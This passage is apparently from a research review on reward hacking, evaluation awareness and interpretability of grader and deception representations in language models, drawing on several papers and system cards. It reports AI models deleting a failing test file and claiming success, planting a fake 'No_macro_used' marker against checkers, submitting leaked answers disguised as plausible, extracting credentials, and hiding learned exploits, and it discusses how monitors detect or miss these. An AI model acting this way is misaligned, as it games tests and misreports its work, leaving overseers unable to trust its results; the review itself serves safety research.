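The discount also helps to settle an unclear point about the measurements. Wu and Tang's method section names the last token of the prompt as the place where they read the score. A language model's attention only looks backwards, so all the answers to a prompt share exactly the same activation at that token, and they would all get the same score and the same discount. If the discount multiplies every reward in a group by *g*, the advantage becomes

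(*g* × *rᵢ* − *g* × mean) / (*g* × standard deviation) = (*rᵢ* − mean) / (standard deviation)

which is what it was before. Subtracting the same penalty from every reward also changes nothing, because the mean falls by the same amount. A score from the last prompt token could therefore not have reduced exploits through either method.

Since the discount worked, the scores must have differed between answers to the same prompt. Most likely, Wu and Tang run the model on the prompt and the finished answer together, and "prompt" in the method section means this combined text. The scores in their training curves probably come from the combined text too, but anyone repeating the experiment should check this in the code, because scores from the prompt alone would lead to different conclusions.

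If the scores include the answer, some of the rise in the shortcut direction may come from the changed text, and the model before RL might score the same answers similarly. *Steering RL Training* provides evidence for this. Its probe used activations from the original Qwen3-4B as it read answers written by trained models, and it separated exploits from other answers with an AUC of 0.99. The training examples included several kinds of exploit and varied function names, so the probe was probably not just detecting one name. The original model almost never exploited, but it already computed the information the probe relied on when it read the code, so RL did not have to create that information.

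When that probe was also used to trigger a penalty during training, none of the runs learned to exploit, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate. When the penalty instead came from the true labels with 10% of them flipped, one of three runs learned the exploit. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of exploits. Another possibility is that most of its errors were false alarms, which don't leave any exploit unpenalized.

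If the scores did come from the last prompt token, a rise would be more informative, because the model's answers couldn't have caused it. It would mean that the model represents the same prompt differently after training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* suggests that such changes are important. In that paper, a penalty kept the model's predictions on prompt tokens close to those of the original model, while leaving its answers free to change. This held exploit rates below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce exploits.

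The near-chance probe result at the last prompt token in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* doesn't contradict this, because that probe could not have detected a change that affects every prompt the same way.

A score read from the answer can be an average over the tokens or a single value. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks whose tests a correct program can't pass. The model's projection on a direction for exploits was particularly volatile just before it decided to exploit. The researchers hypothesize that brief spikes predict exploits better than the average does. If so, the average over a long answer could stay nearly flat while the representation becomes active at the one moment that matters, and a flat curve for evaluation awareness would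 be even less conclusive.

### Why the two studies can disagree

Beigi and colleagues measure how well a model can describe a grader when asked about it. Wu and Tang measure how much the model's ordinary answers resemble general statements about shortcuts, deception and being tested. A model that learns to replace the tests out of habit could have a rising shortcut score without getting better at describing what graders check. The copy that Beigi and colleagues trained with the gold grader showed the opposite pattern. It used exploits on 3% of problems but could still explain the exploits almost as well as before.

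The exploits may also require different amounts of knowledge about the grader. Fooling a test with an object that counts as equal to anything requires code that is useful only because of how the test compares results, while replacing `run_tests()` requires only defining a function named in the prompt. This might explain why Wu and Tang's models learned their exploit thoroughly at 3 to 4 billion parameters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the other study hardly learned to exploit at all. This is only a guess, because the models come from different families and the environments differ in many other ways. In *Steering RL Training*, the exploit rate after training was only about 21% when the prompt explained that `run_tests()` checks test cases and raises an error on failure. That result comes from a single run, but it suggests that more information about a grader doesn't necessarily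 lead to more exploits.

Running each team's measurement on the other's models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Applying Wu and Tang's sentences to the fixed programs that Beigi and colleagues use would be easy and would remove the effect of changing text. To see whether the exploits of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B came with any better understanding of the tests, researchers could ask both models at each step what a limited grader would miss.

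Neither study, however, directly measures the simplest grader representation, "a program will score this", because both build their directions by subtracting one group of texts from another, and the grader is often present in both groups. The same is true of Meek and colleagues' direction, which is built by comparing moments when the model decides to exploit with moments when it declines. The tests are equally relevant to both. The words most associated with the exploit end of that direction include "trick" and "disguise", and none of the top words refers to a test or a score. To find the simple representation, researchers would need pairs of programming prompts that differ only in whether an automated test will score the answer. They could then track the resulting direction at the last prompt token through a run that rewards exploits and a run with a robust grader, without asking the model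 about graders.

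## Evaluation-related features in Anthropic's production models

The models in those two studies have at most 14 billion parameters, and each learned from one kind of task. Commercial models learn from a large mixture of tasks, and Anthropic has published several analyses of the internals of its Claude models. It found that features for fake and fictional content became more active during the later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that suppressing such features made the model misbehave slightly more often. These findings are good evidence that some representation related to being tested became more prominent, but weak evidence about exploits, because the tests had no flawed grader and Anthropic reported no run with a robust grader. In its 2026 reports, Anthropic looks directly for representations of graders, although most of the detailed evidence comes from single transcripts.

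### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first examination of a frontier model's internals before release. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, all the training that follows pretraining. They checked that the autoencoder also fit other snapshots, then ran it on an early post-training snapshot and on the final model. They ranked the features by how much their average activation over tokens increased between the two.

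They used eight sets of text. Four contain scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave: synthetic honeypots (invented tasks that give the model a chance to do harm), a blackmail suite, research sabotage and financial crimes. Two others elicit the model's opinions and test whether it flatters users. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, serve mainly as controls.

Anthropic picked out four features that rose on the misalignment tests. The first, for fake or suspicious content, is active on false statements and invented terms and promotes words like "fake" and "fraud". The second promotes "fictional". The third is active on text that looks machine-generated or nonsensical and promotes "lorem", the first word of a standard placeholder text. The fourth is active on discussions of AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an online community that often writes about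 AI safety. The table gives each feature's rank among the ten largest increases on each test.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot column is the best evidence because the researchers measured its activations only on the prompts, so the model's own writing cannot explain the increase. For the other three tests, they included the model's responses, and later snapshots more often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. A feature for fictional content could be responding to those sentences.

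Besides the four features, the lists included others with no obvious connection to testing. A feature for colons after field names in the JSON data format was in the top ten on three of the four tests. So was a feature for sexual role-play, which ranked first on financial crimes. The role-play feature may respond to role-play of any kind, which would fit Anthropic's interpretation, but the example shows how much that interpretation depends on the labels that people and language models gave the features.

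The controls are fairly reassuring. Feature activations hardly changed on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on chat questions, but almost all of the ten features that changed most were for conversation format, such as the colon after "Human". On the flattery test, features for factual explanation rose, which is consistent with the model flattering less. On the misalignment tests, the most notable decreases were in a feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas and a feature for prompts that describe misaligned AIs. On the opinion questions, a feature for an AI reflecting on itself fell most.

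### Amplifying the change in outputs

Anthropic also compared outputs, with a technique from the interpretability company Goodfire called logit diff amplification. Before a language model chooses its next token, it computes a score, or logit, for every possible token. The technique exaggerates whatever changed between an earlier model and the target model:

amplified logits = target logits + α (target logits − earlier logits)

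Setting α to −1 gives the earlier model, 0 gives the target model, and 1 goes past the target by the same amount as the change between the two models. Suppose the first word of a remark about being tested has a probability of 2% in the earlier model and 10% in the target. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same relative to one another, α = 1 raises it to about 38%.

When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypots, the model called the scenarios tests more often, and often earlier in its response. In one scenario, a company's board is about to divide up the monitoring system that the model runs, and the model could tamper with files to prevent this. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified model began by noting that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

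Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 might represent evaluations even when it is unlikely to mention them, since its logits contain that information. That is possible, but training that only made the model more inclined to write such remarks would produce the same result. Amplification also exaggerates every other difference between the models. For example, it made the model blunter with users who stated incorrect facts, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery.

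### Inhibiting the directions

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were dictionary features, including the four above and others for concepts such as fantasy and living in a simulation. The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

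| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, highest rate with one direction inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but inhibiting most of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or left it at zero. Inhibiting ten random features of the same size reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. The highest rate is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the largest of 14 results. The random features are a weaker control for the four directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic did not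 scale those four to the same size.

In one honeypot, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students and can delete the evidence without leaving a log. Normally it refused to do so, without mentioning a test. When the researchers inhibited a direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. Anthropic also notes that the steered model didn't reason about the deletion at all, so the intervention may just have made it less thoughtful.

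The feature for fake or suspicious content is also hard to interpret because many of these scenarios involve fraud or a cover-up, and the feature promotes the word "fraud". Inhibiting it might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic considers it less likely that its features mix the two effects, because its paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode ethics. This argument supports the prompts more than it supports this feature. However, a longer test, in which another AI model played the model's environment, provides some evidence against the objection. With this feature inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use", even though it recognised, and wrote, that doing so violated the policy.

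The researchers repeated the inhibition on an early snapshot and found larger effects than in the final model. On the honeypots, the inhibited snapshot sometimes took misaligned actions at a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4. The fake-content feature therefore became more active during post-training, but inhibiting such directions had less effect. Whether the feature became more prominent may depend on whether prominence is measured by activation or by effect on behaviour. Anthropic attributes the smaller effect to the final model also having become better behaved for reasons unrelated to recognising tests, which seems plausible.

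Without steering, the features predicted behaviour only weakly, and most of the variation came from something else. The researchers took ten responses to each honeypot prompt from the early snapshot. Among those that didn't mention a test, the four features' activations on the prompt separated misaligned responses from the rest slightly better than chance.

### More salient or new

Anthropic concludes that the model could probably recognise evaluations near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more salient. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying evaluations when asked, compared with earlier models.

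The feature comparison alone could hardly have led to a different conclusion, because a fixed dictionary can't reveal a direction it lacks. The Institute's result doesn't depend on the dictionary, but it comes from comparing what finished models can do when asked. The inhibition results on the early snapshot are probably the best support for Anthropic's reading. Those directions already affected the snapshot's behaviour, so later post-training can't have created them.

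Anthropic suspects that recognising a test improves the model's behaviour simply by reminding it of its ethical principles. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that rose. With the directions inhibited, the model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own, which also fits this explanation. But Anthropic acknowledges that the absence of a deception feature from a top-ten list is weak evidence.

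### Whether rewarded exploits caused the rise

This comparison doesn't connect the rise to exploits. The honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training. Even if every grader was sound, repeatedly rewarding the model for refusing in such scenarios could strengthen its representation of their common style, including the invented companies and convenient gaps in monitoring. The two snapshots also differ by nearly all of post-training, including safety training and RL on many kinds of task. Without a robust-grader run from the same early snapshot, researchers can't separate the effect of any flawed graders from the effects of other training.

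Also, none of the eight sets of text consists of programming problems with tests, where an effect of exploits would be easiest to find. No feature in the published top tens has a label about graders, scores or unit tests. A feature for "a program will score this" could have become much more active on programming tasks without appearing in these results.

Recognising tests could also be an exploit in a less direct way. A grader in safety training might reward good behaviour in artificial scenarios, while developers want it in real ones. A model that behaves well only when a scenario looks artificial would then earn full reward without doing what the developers intended. The inhibition results suggest that this accounts for at most a small part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on these tests. On financial crimes, the model rarely mentioned a test and never misbehaved, with or without steering.

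Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, provides a rough comparison because Anthropic left honeypot-like prompts out of its training. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but inhibiting similar directions had little effect on its rate of misaligned actions. This would make sense if the honeypots had taught Sonnet 4.5 to connect recognising a test with behaving well, while its ability to recognise tests had another source. However, the two models differ in many other ways, including size.

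### Watching features during reinforcement learning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how researchers monitored features during training. They chose features in advance for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness. At intervals they sampled transcripts from training, recorded each feature's highest activation, and flagged any transcript where it exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. The researchers fixed some of the problems they found but never used the activations as a training reward.

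In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for anything related to how its task would be scored and eventually found files with the grading criteria. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worries that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

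Examples like these show what features can reveal in individual transcripts, but not whether a feature became more prominent over the run, because Anthropic does not report how activations changed. It could probably measure this with little compute by applying the same features to a fixed set of programming prompts at each saved checkpoint.

A separate experiment compared the model before and after post-training. The researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had done something wrong, cut them off just before the action, and had the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and was overeager more often than the pretrained model, but concealed things and took destructive actions modestly less often. Choosing transcripts this way probably makes increases easier to find, since a post-trained model had already taken each of these actions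 once. Anthropic also notes that the transcripts may contain subtle misbehaviour that the pretrained model then continues.

The researchers mostly failed to explain these changes with features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed over post-training, and they found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activation. Searching the training data for key phrases worked better in some cases, because it found examples that had directly reinforced similar actions. Anthropic suggests that at least some of the changes come from such data rather than from a general internal mechanism. This is a serious problem for explaining exploits with a list of the features whose activation rose most.

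Steering results can also be misleading. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Steering away from a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search, and the model continued with ordinary methods. Steering towards the feature also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the misbehaviour before stronger steering suppressed it. A grader feature might behave the same way, so researchers should try several strengths in both directions before deciding what it does.

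### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's 2026 analyses also use a method that needs no dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that translate an activation into text and back. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

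‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by RL, with the negative of this error as its reward.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer initially writes nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tune both models on summaries of text that Claude wrote. After this fine-tuning, the descriptions typically account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, which rises to 60–80% after RL. Minimizing the error does not require a description to be readable or true. Readability comes from the initial fine-tuning and a penalty on drifting away from it.

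The descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no ground truth for claims about what a model suspects or intends.

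For test recognition, the researchers checked whether the descriptions change when they should. They sampled 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never explicitly mentioned a test. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to sound more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory, lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested.

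These results show that the method responds to something related to test recognition, but the percentages have no absolute meaning because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. With that many tokens, a false-alarm rate of 1% per token would flag 39% of transcripts. The method can also miss cases: on a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model stated openly, and even tokens next to an explicit remark about testing often showed no sign of it.

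In another experiment, a line in the system prompt defined a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the activation at that one token, which made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model's choice seems to have depended on its representation of what would be rewarded. However, the behaviour is fragile and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface. The prompt also stated the reward outright, which training tasks often don't do.

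If researchers compare checkpoints using a separate verbalizer for each, started from a copy of that checkpoint, RL may have changed how readily the verbalizer writes about graders as well as what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started one verbalizer from a model with planted beliefs about reward systems, and it described those beliefs although its own training text never mentioned them. Researchers should instead apply a single verbalizer to both checkpoints, on the same text. The team reports that verbalizers seem to transfer between versions of a model, but hasn't studied this carefully.

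### Unspoken awareness of tests and graders

Anthropic applied an activation verbalizer to Mythos Preview at the token just before each of the model's turns in conversations from automated behaviour tests. The researchers had first removed conversations that openly mentioned evaluation. About 83% of turns showed no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, which was mostly unspoken. In 465 transcripts of real programming work, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed unspoken awareness.

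The difference is large, but the test conversations are also more dramatic. In one, for example, someone tries to buy enriched uranium, and a verbalizer might describe any such conversation as a safety evaluation, whether or not it is one. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A second measurement used a direction computed from prompts with and without a statement that they are tests, and it agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. When the researchers inhibited three related directions in an earlier version of the model, it cooperated more with misuse, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited.

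Two training transcripts are more relevant to exploits. In one, the task forbade macros, a kind of script. The model used them anyway and set an unused variable, No_macro_used, to "True". The verbalizer described this as a marker for potential checkers and a possible way to evade detection, although the model wrote nothing about a grader. In the other, the model had to repair code so that five failing tests would pass, without changing the test files. Its repair made a different test fail, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

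A representation of a grader is unsurprising in the second case because, according to the prompt, most of the reward would come from passing the failing tests. The first case is more striking because the unused variable would make little sense unless somebody or something might check the program. But the model could have learned to add such markers because they earned reward. The verbalizer also reads programs like this one through the activations, so it could have supplied the explanation itself. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's behavior.

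The sparse autoencoder had no feature for grader awareness in the second transcript, though it did have one for knowingly breaking rules. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer because it gave the same result on so many tokens, and suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary is too small. If that's right, a comparison based on this dictionary would completely miss a growing grader representation. But the verbalizer may instead overstate grader awareness. Computing a direction from prompts with and without a grader, and measuring it on the same tokens, would help decide between these explanations.

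In another episode, the features did distinguish an accident from the model's use of it. The model was told not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search returned the answer to its task. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number with a confidence interval chosen to look "tight but not implausibly tight".

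### Later models in 2026

Among sources on production models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, comes closest to answering the question about graders. Researchers ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. Anthropic reports that grader awareness increased during training, varied between kinds of coding task, and was lower in deployment. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. An article about the card by Digital Applied (2026) reports that in the coding environments most open to grader hacking, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% this awareness was exploitative.

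This is evidence that a grader representation can become more prominent during commercial training and has some effect on output. The reported effect is on communication, which doesn't show that the representation causes exploits. If each measurement used the answers the model was writing at that stage of training, changes in the text could explain part of the increase. Representing what a grader requires is also useful to an honest model, so the increase might have appeared with sound graders too.

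One transcript shows why hidden awareness of being evaluated is hard to separate from an exploit. A coding agent found the reference solution to its task in the project's history, which it wasn't forbidden to read. It copied a name from that solution, justified the name in its reasoning as reasonably concise, and didn't mention the source in its final report. The verbalizer described reasoning that had to look like good engineering and not just like matching the grader. Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be false and shouldn't be treated as reliable readings of a model's thoughts.

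In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that some computer-use tasks in production training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related reward hacking had spread to tasks outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later runs. It also found that the model mentioned graders more often in coding tasks than in alignment tasks during training, and that the model's overall rate of successful cheating in RL was among the lowest of recent models.

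The credential tasks are better for studying exploits than the honeypots were, because Anthropic knows which tasks had the flaw. It could retrain from a snapshot from before those tasks, once with the flawed graders and once with corrected ones, and run both models on the same held-out prompts. If a grader feature rose only with the flawed graders, that would be the first such result from a production model.

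## Deception, persona and grader-bias features after training on exploits

Learning to exploit a grader may do more than strengthen a model's representation of that grader. A model that often cheats on tests might start to answer like a dishonest character in general, and the features that represent that character could become more active. OpenAI found such a feature in models trained on bad advice, and it was also more active in a model trained to imitate exploits. OpenAI didn't report whether the same happened in a model that learned exploits through RL, and there is little evidence that such features cause exploits.

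### A feature for a toxic persona

Fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on programs with security flaws makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues sought to explain this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in a single area, such as health or car maintenance, and other copies on correct advice. They then applied the same sparse autoencoder to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and was trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

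The team ran the models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and looked for malicious answers. Ten features had the strongest effects when the team limited incoherent answers to 10%.

Feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect on behaviour, although its number reflects that nine other features increased more. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it is very active on prompts that try to get around safety training by giving the model a new personality, and its peak activation separates these prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

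Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. The size of the feature's increase also separated all the misaligned models from the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give such advice.

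Later work at OpenAI found that ranking features by how much they increase can miss important features that fall. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is normally active at the start of every assistant reply and fell more than any other after training on bad advice. Restoring it brought malicious answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Suppressing features of this type in the original model often had only a limited effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them doesn't seem to be enough to cause it.

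The other weakness is that a large change in activation need not affect the output, as Guo, Li and Chen also found. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use a similar gradient-based prediction to estimate each feature's effect on an answer from a single model:

δ = −(*g*·*d*) × ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the answer's loss, the negative logarithm of its probability. If, along *d*, the gradient is −0.2 and the activation is 3 above average, δ is 0.6, so returning the activation to its average should multiply the answer's probability by about *e*^−0.6, or 0.55.

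They computed δ for malicious and acceptable answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 features whose δ differed most between the two. More of these features could steer the model towards or away from malicious answers than among the 100 features whose activation had changed most. The method would suit exploits because a partly trained model that cheats on only some attempts produces both exploits and honest programs for the same problem.

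### Models that learned to cheat on unit tests

Wang and colleagues also studied exploits, using two pairs of models. In the first pair, two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family went through RL on the same kinds of programming problems. One copy had a weak grader that didn't detect when the model modified the tests, and that copy learned to cheat about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and, at the same training step, almost never tried to cheat.

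In the second pair, the team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming answers that modified the tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results. They fine-tuned the other copy on answers that didn't cheat.

None of the four models gave malicious answers to the 44 questions, so the team tried three tests of less obvious misbehaviour and compared each cheating model with its honest counterpart.

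| Test | Misbehaviour | o3-mini, rewarded for exploits | GPT-4o, trained on examples of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool deception | Confidently answering a question that requires a tool the model doesn't have | Higher | Higher |
| Oversight sabotage | Removing a safety mechanism that conflicts with the model's task | Higher | Higher |
| Impossible facts | Inventing answers about events after the model's knowledge ends | No clear increase | Higher |

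During RL, tool deception rose in the o3-mini model with the weak grader and fell in the one with the strict grader, so part of the final gap comes from the second model becoming less deceptive. The increase in tool deception is stronger evidence of a change in character than the oversight sabotage result, because tool deception is less similar to the training task. In one sabotage scenario, the model can make a system more efficient by removing its safety checks, which is similar to passing a test by disabling it. A model could carry over that strategy without becoming dishonest in general.

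#### What happened to the features

On the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o model trained on exploits than in its honest counterpart, though less active than in models trained on bad advice. Wang and colleagues regard this as a possible early warning, since the model had given no malicious answers. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples in another experiment, the feature rose with only 5% bad examples, while malicious answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the models trained with 5% bad examples never gave malicious answers on this test, so the rise would be a false alarm if used to predict them.

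The researchers then looked for features specific to exploits, starting with the 100 that were most active on the prompts from the three tests after the exploit training. One was active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced the second-largest increase in tool deception of any feature. A feature for descriptions of crimes raised oversight sabotage most. Both features raised all three kinds of misbehaviour, while the toxic persona feature, which best explains malicious answers after training on bad advice, raised only oversight sabotage and invented facts. The toxic persona feature therefore doesn't seem to explain tool deception, the most informative effect of training on exploits.

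These experiments leave a large gap because the team reports only behaviour, not feature activations, for the o3-mini model, which learned exploits through RL. It reports activations only for GPT-4o, which learned exploits from examples. The steering experiments measured deception and sabotage, but not whether a model cheats on programming tests.

### Imitating exploits and being rewarded for them

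The gap matters because imitation strengthens whatever the example answers contain, while GRPO strengthens only what distinguishes high-scoring answers from the rest of their group. Suppose a persona makes the model write more sly comments but doesn't affect how often it cheats. Imitating answers that contain sly comments would strengthen the persona. GRPO would not directly strengthen it, because exploits and honest programs would be equally likely to contain such comments.

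Wang and colleagues provide good evidence for the first half of this argument. Without any fine-tuning, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature lowered its loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Activating the feature therefore immediately helps a model that is learning to imitate bad advice. Running the same test on the exploit examples would show whether the feature lowers the loss on them too.

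RL can also bring out a persona that helps the model earn reward. o3-mini models rewarded for giving wrong advice became misaligned, and their written reasoning more often mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT". A malicious persona is well suited to giving wrong advice, but it is less clear that one would help with unit tests, where the model mostly needs to know a trick, such as exiting before the tests run.

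Other experiments mostly fit this difference. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned models on exploits in harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown, though the researchers say more realistic training is needed to confirm the result. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model trained only with RL learned exploits for particular contexts and changed little otherwise. Some of the variation between studies may come from the choice of model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that exploits learned through fine-tuning spread to new programming problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

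#### Documents about exploits

Training on descriptions of exploits can affect a model even if the text contains no exploits to imitate. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the three exploits Beigi and colleagues studied. This raised the overall misalignment score of two of the models before any RL.

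They then ran RL on programming problems where the exploits worked. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, and one version later framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test. Its overall misalignment score was 12.8%, among the highest in the study. However, a model trained the same way with the exploits disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the effect of the exploits less clear. The increase was clearer in the larger Olmo model.

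#### Monitoring a model that imitates exploits

The monitor that Wilhelm and colleagues built in March 2026 has the same limitation as the GPT-4o result, because their models also learned from examples of exploits. These came from *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of exploits in harmless tasks. The main text describes training on these examples, but the appendix lists GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, as the algorithm.

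The monitor uses sparse autoencoder features from each of the last four layers. Its classifier learned to distinguish between a version of the model trained on exploits and one trained on ordinary instructions. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over an answer and flags the answer as an exploit if the average is at least 0.5. The table gives F1 scores for these two versions and for others trained on mixtures of the two datasets, with GPT-4o's judgements as the correct labels.

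| Share of exploit examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to judge without knowing how many answers were exploits. If a fraction *p* are exploits, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 score of

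2*p* / (1 + *p*)

which is 0.86 when *p* is 75%. A score of 0.784 for a model trained entirely on exploits could therefore be worse than flagging everything. The scores at 5% and 10% would be more impressive if exploits were rare there, because the monitor had never seen those versions.

The signal also changed over the course of an answer. In Llama it was strongest early in the written reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. This timing could reflect when each model works out how to exploit the scoring rule, or when its writing most resembles the exploit examples.

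### A model taught the biases of its grader

Developers often tune chat models with a grader called a reward model, which is trained to imitate human judgements. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used example answers and RL to teach Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

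The model also exploited the other five biases, which it knew only from the documents, so it had learned more than 47 separate habits. When a news article in the prompt described a new bias of reward models, the model often exploited that too, and did so more than it followed biases attributed to people such as mathematicians. Versions trained without the documents did these things much less, so the documents contributed to the behaviour.

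#### What led the auditors to the objective

Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. Three of them had access to the training data, in which the invented documents made up one in 10,000 documents in a large collection of pretraining text.

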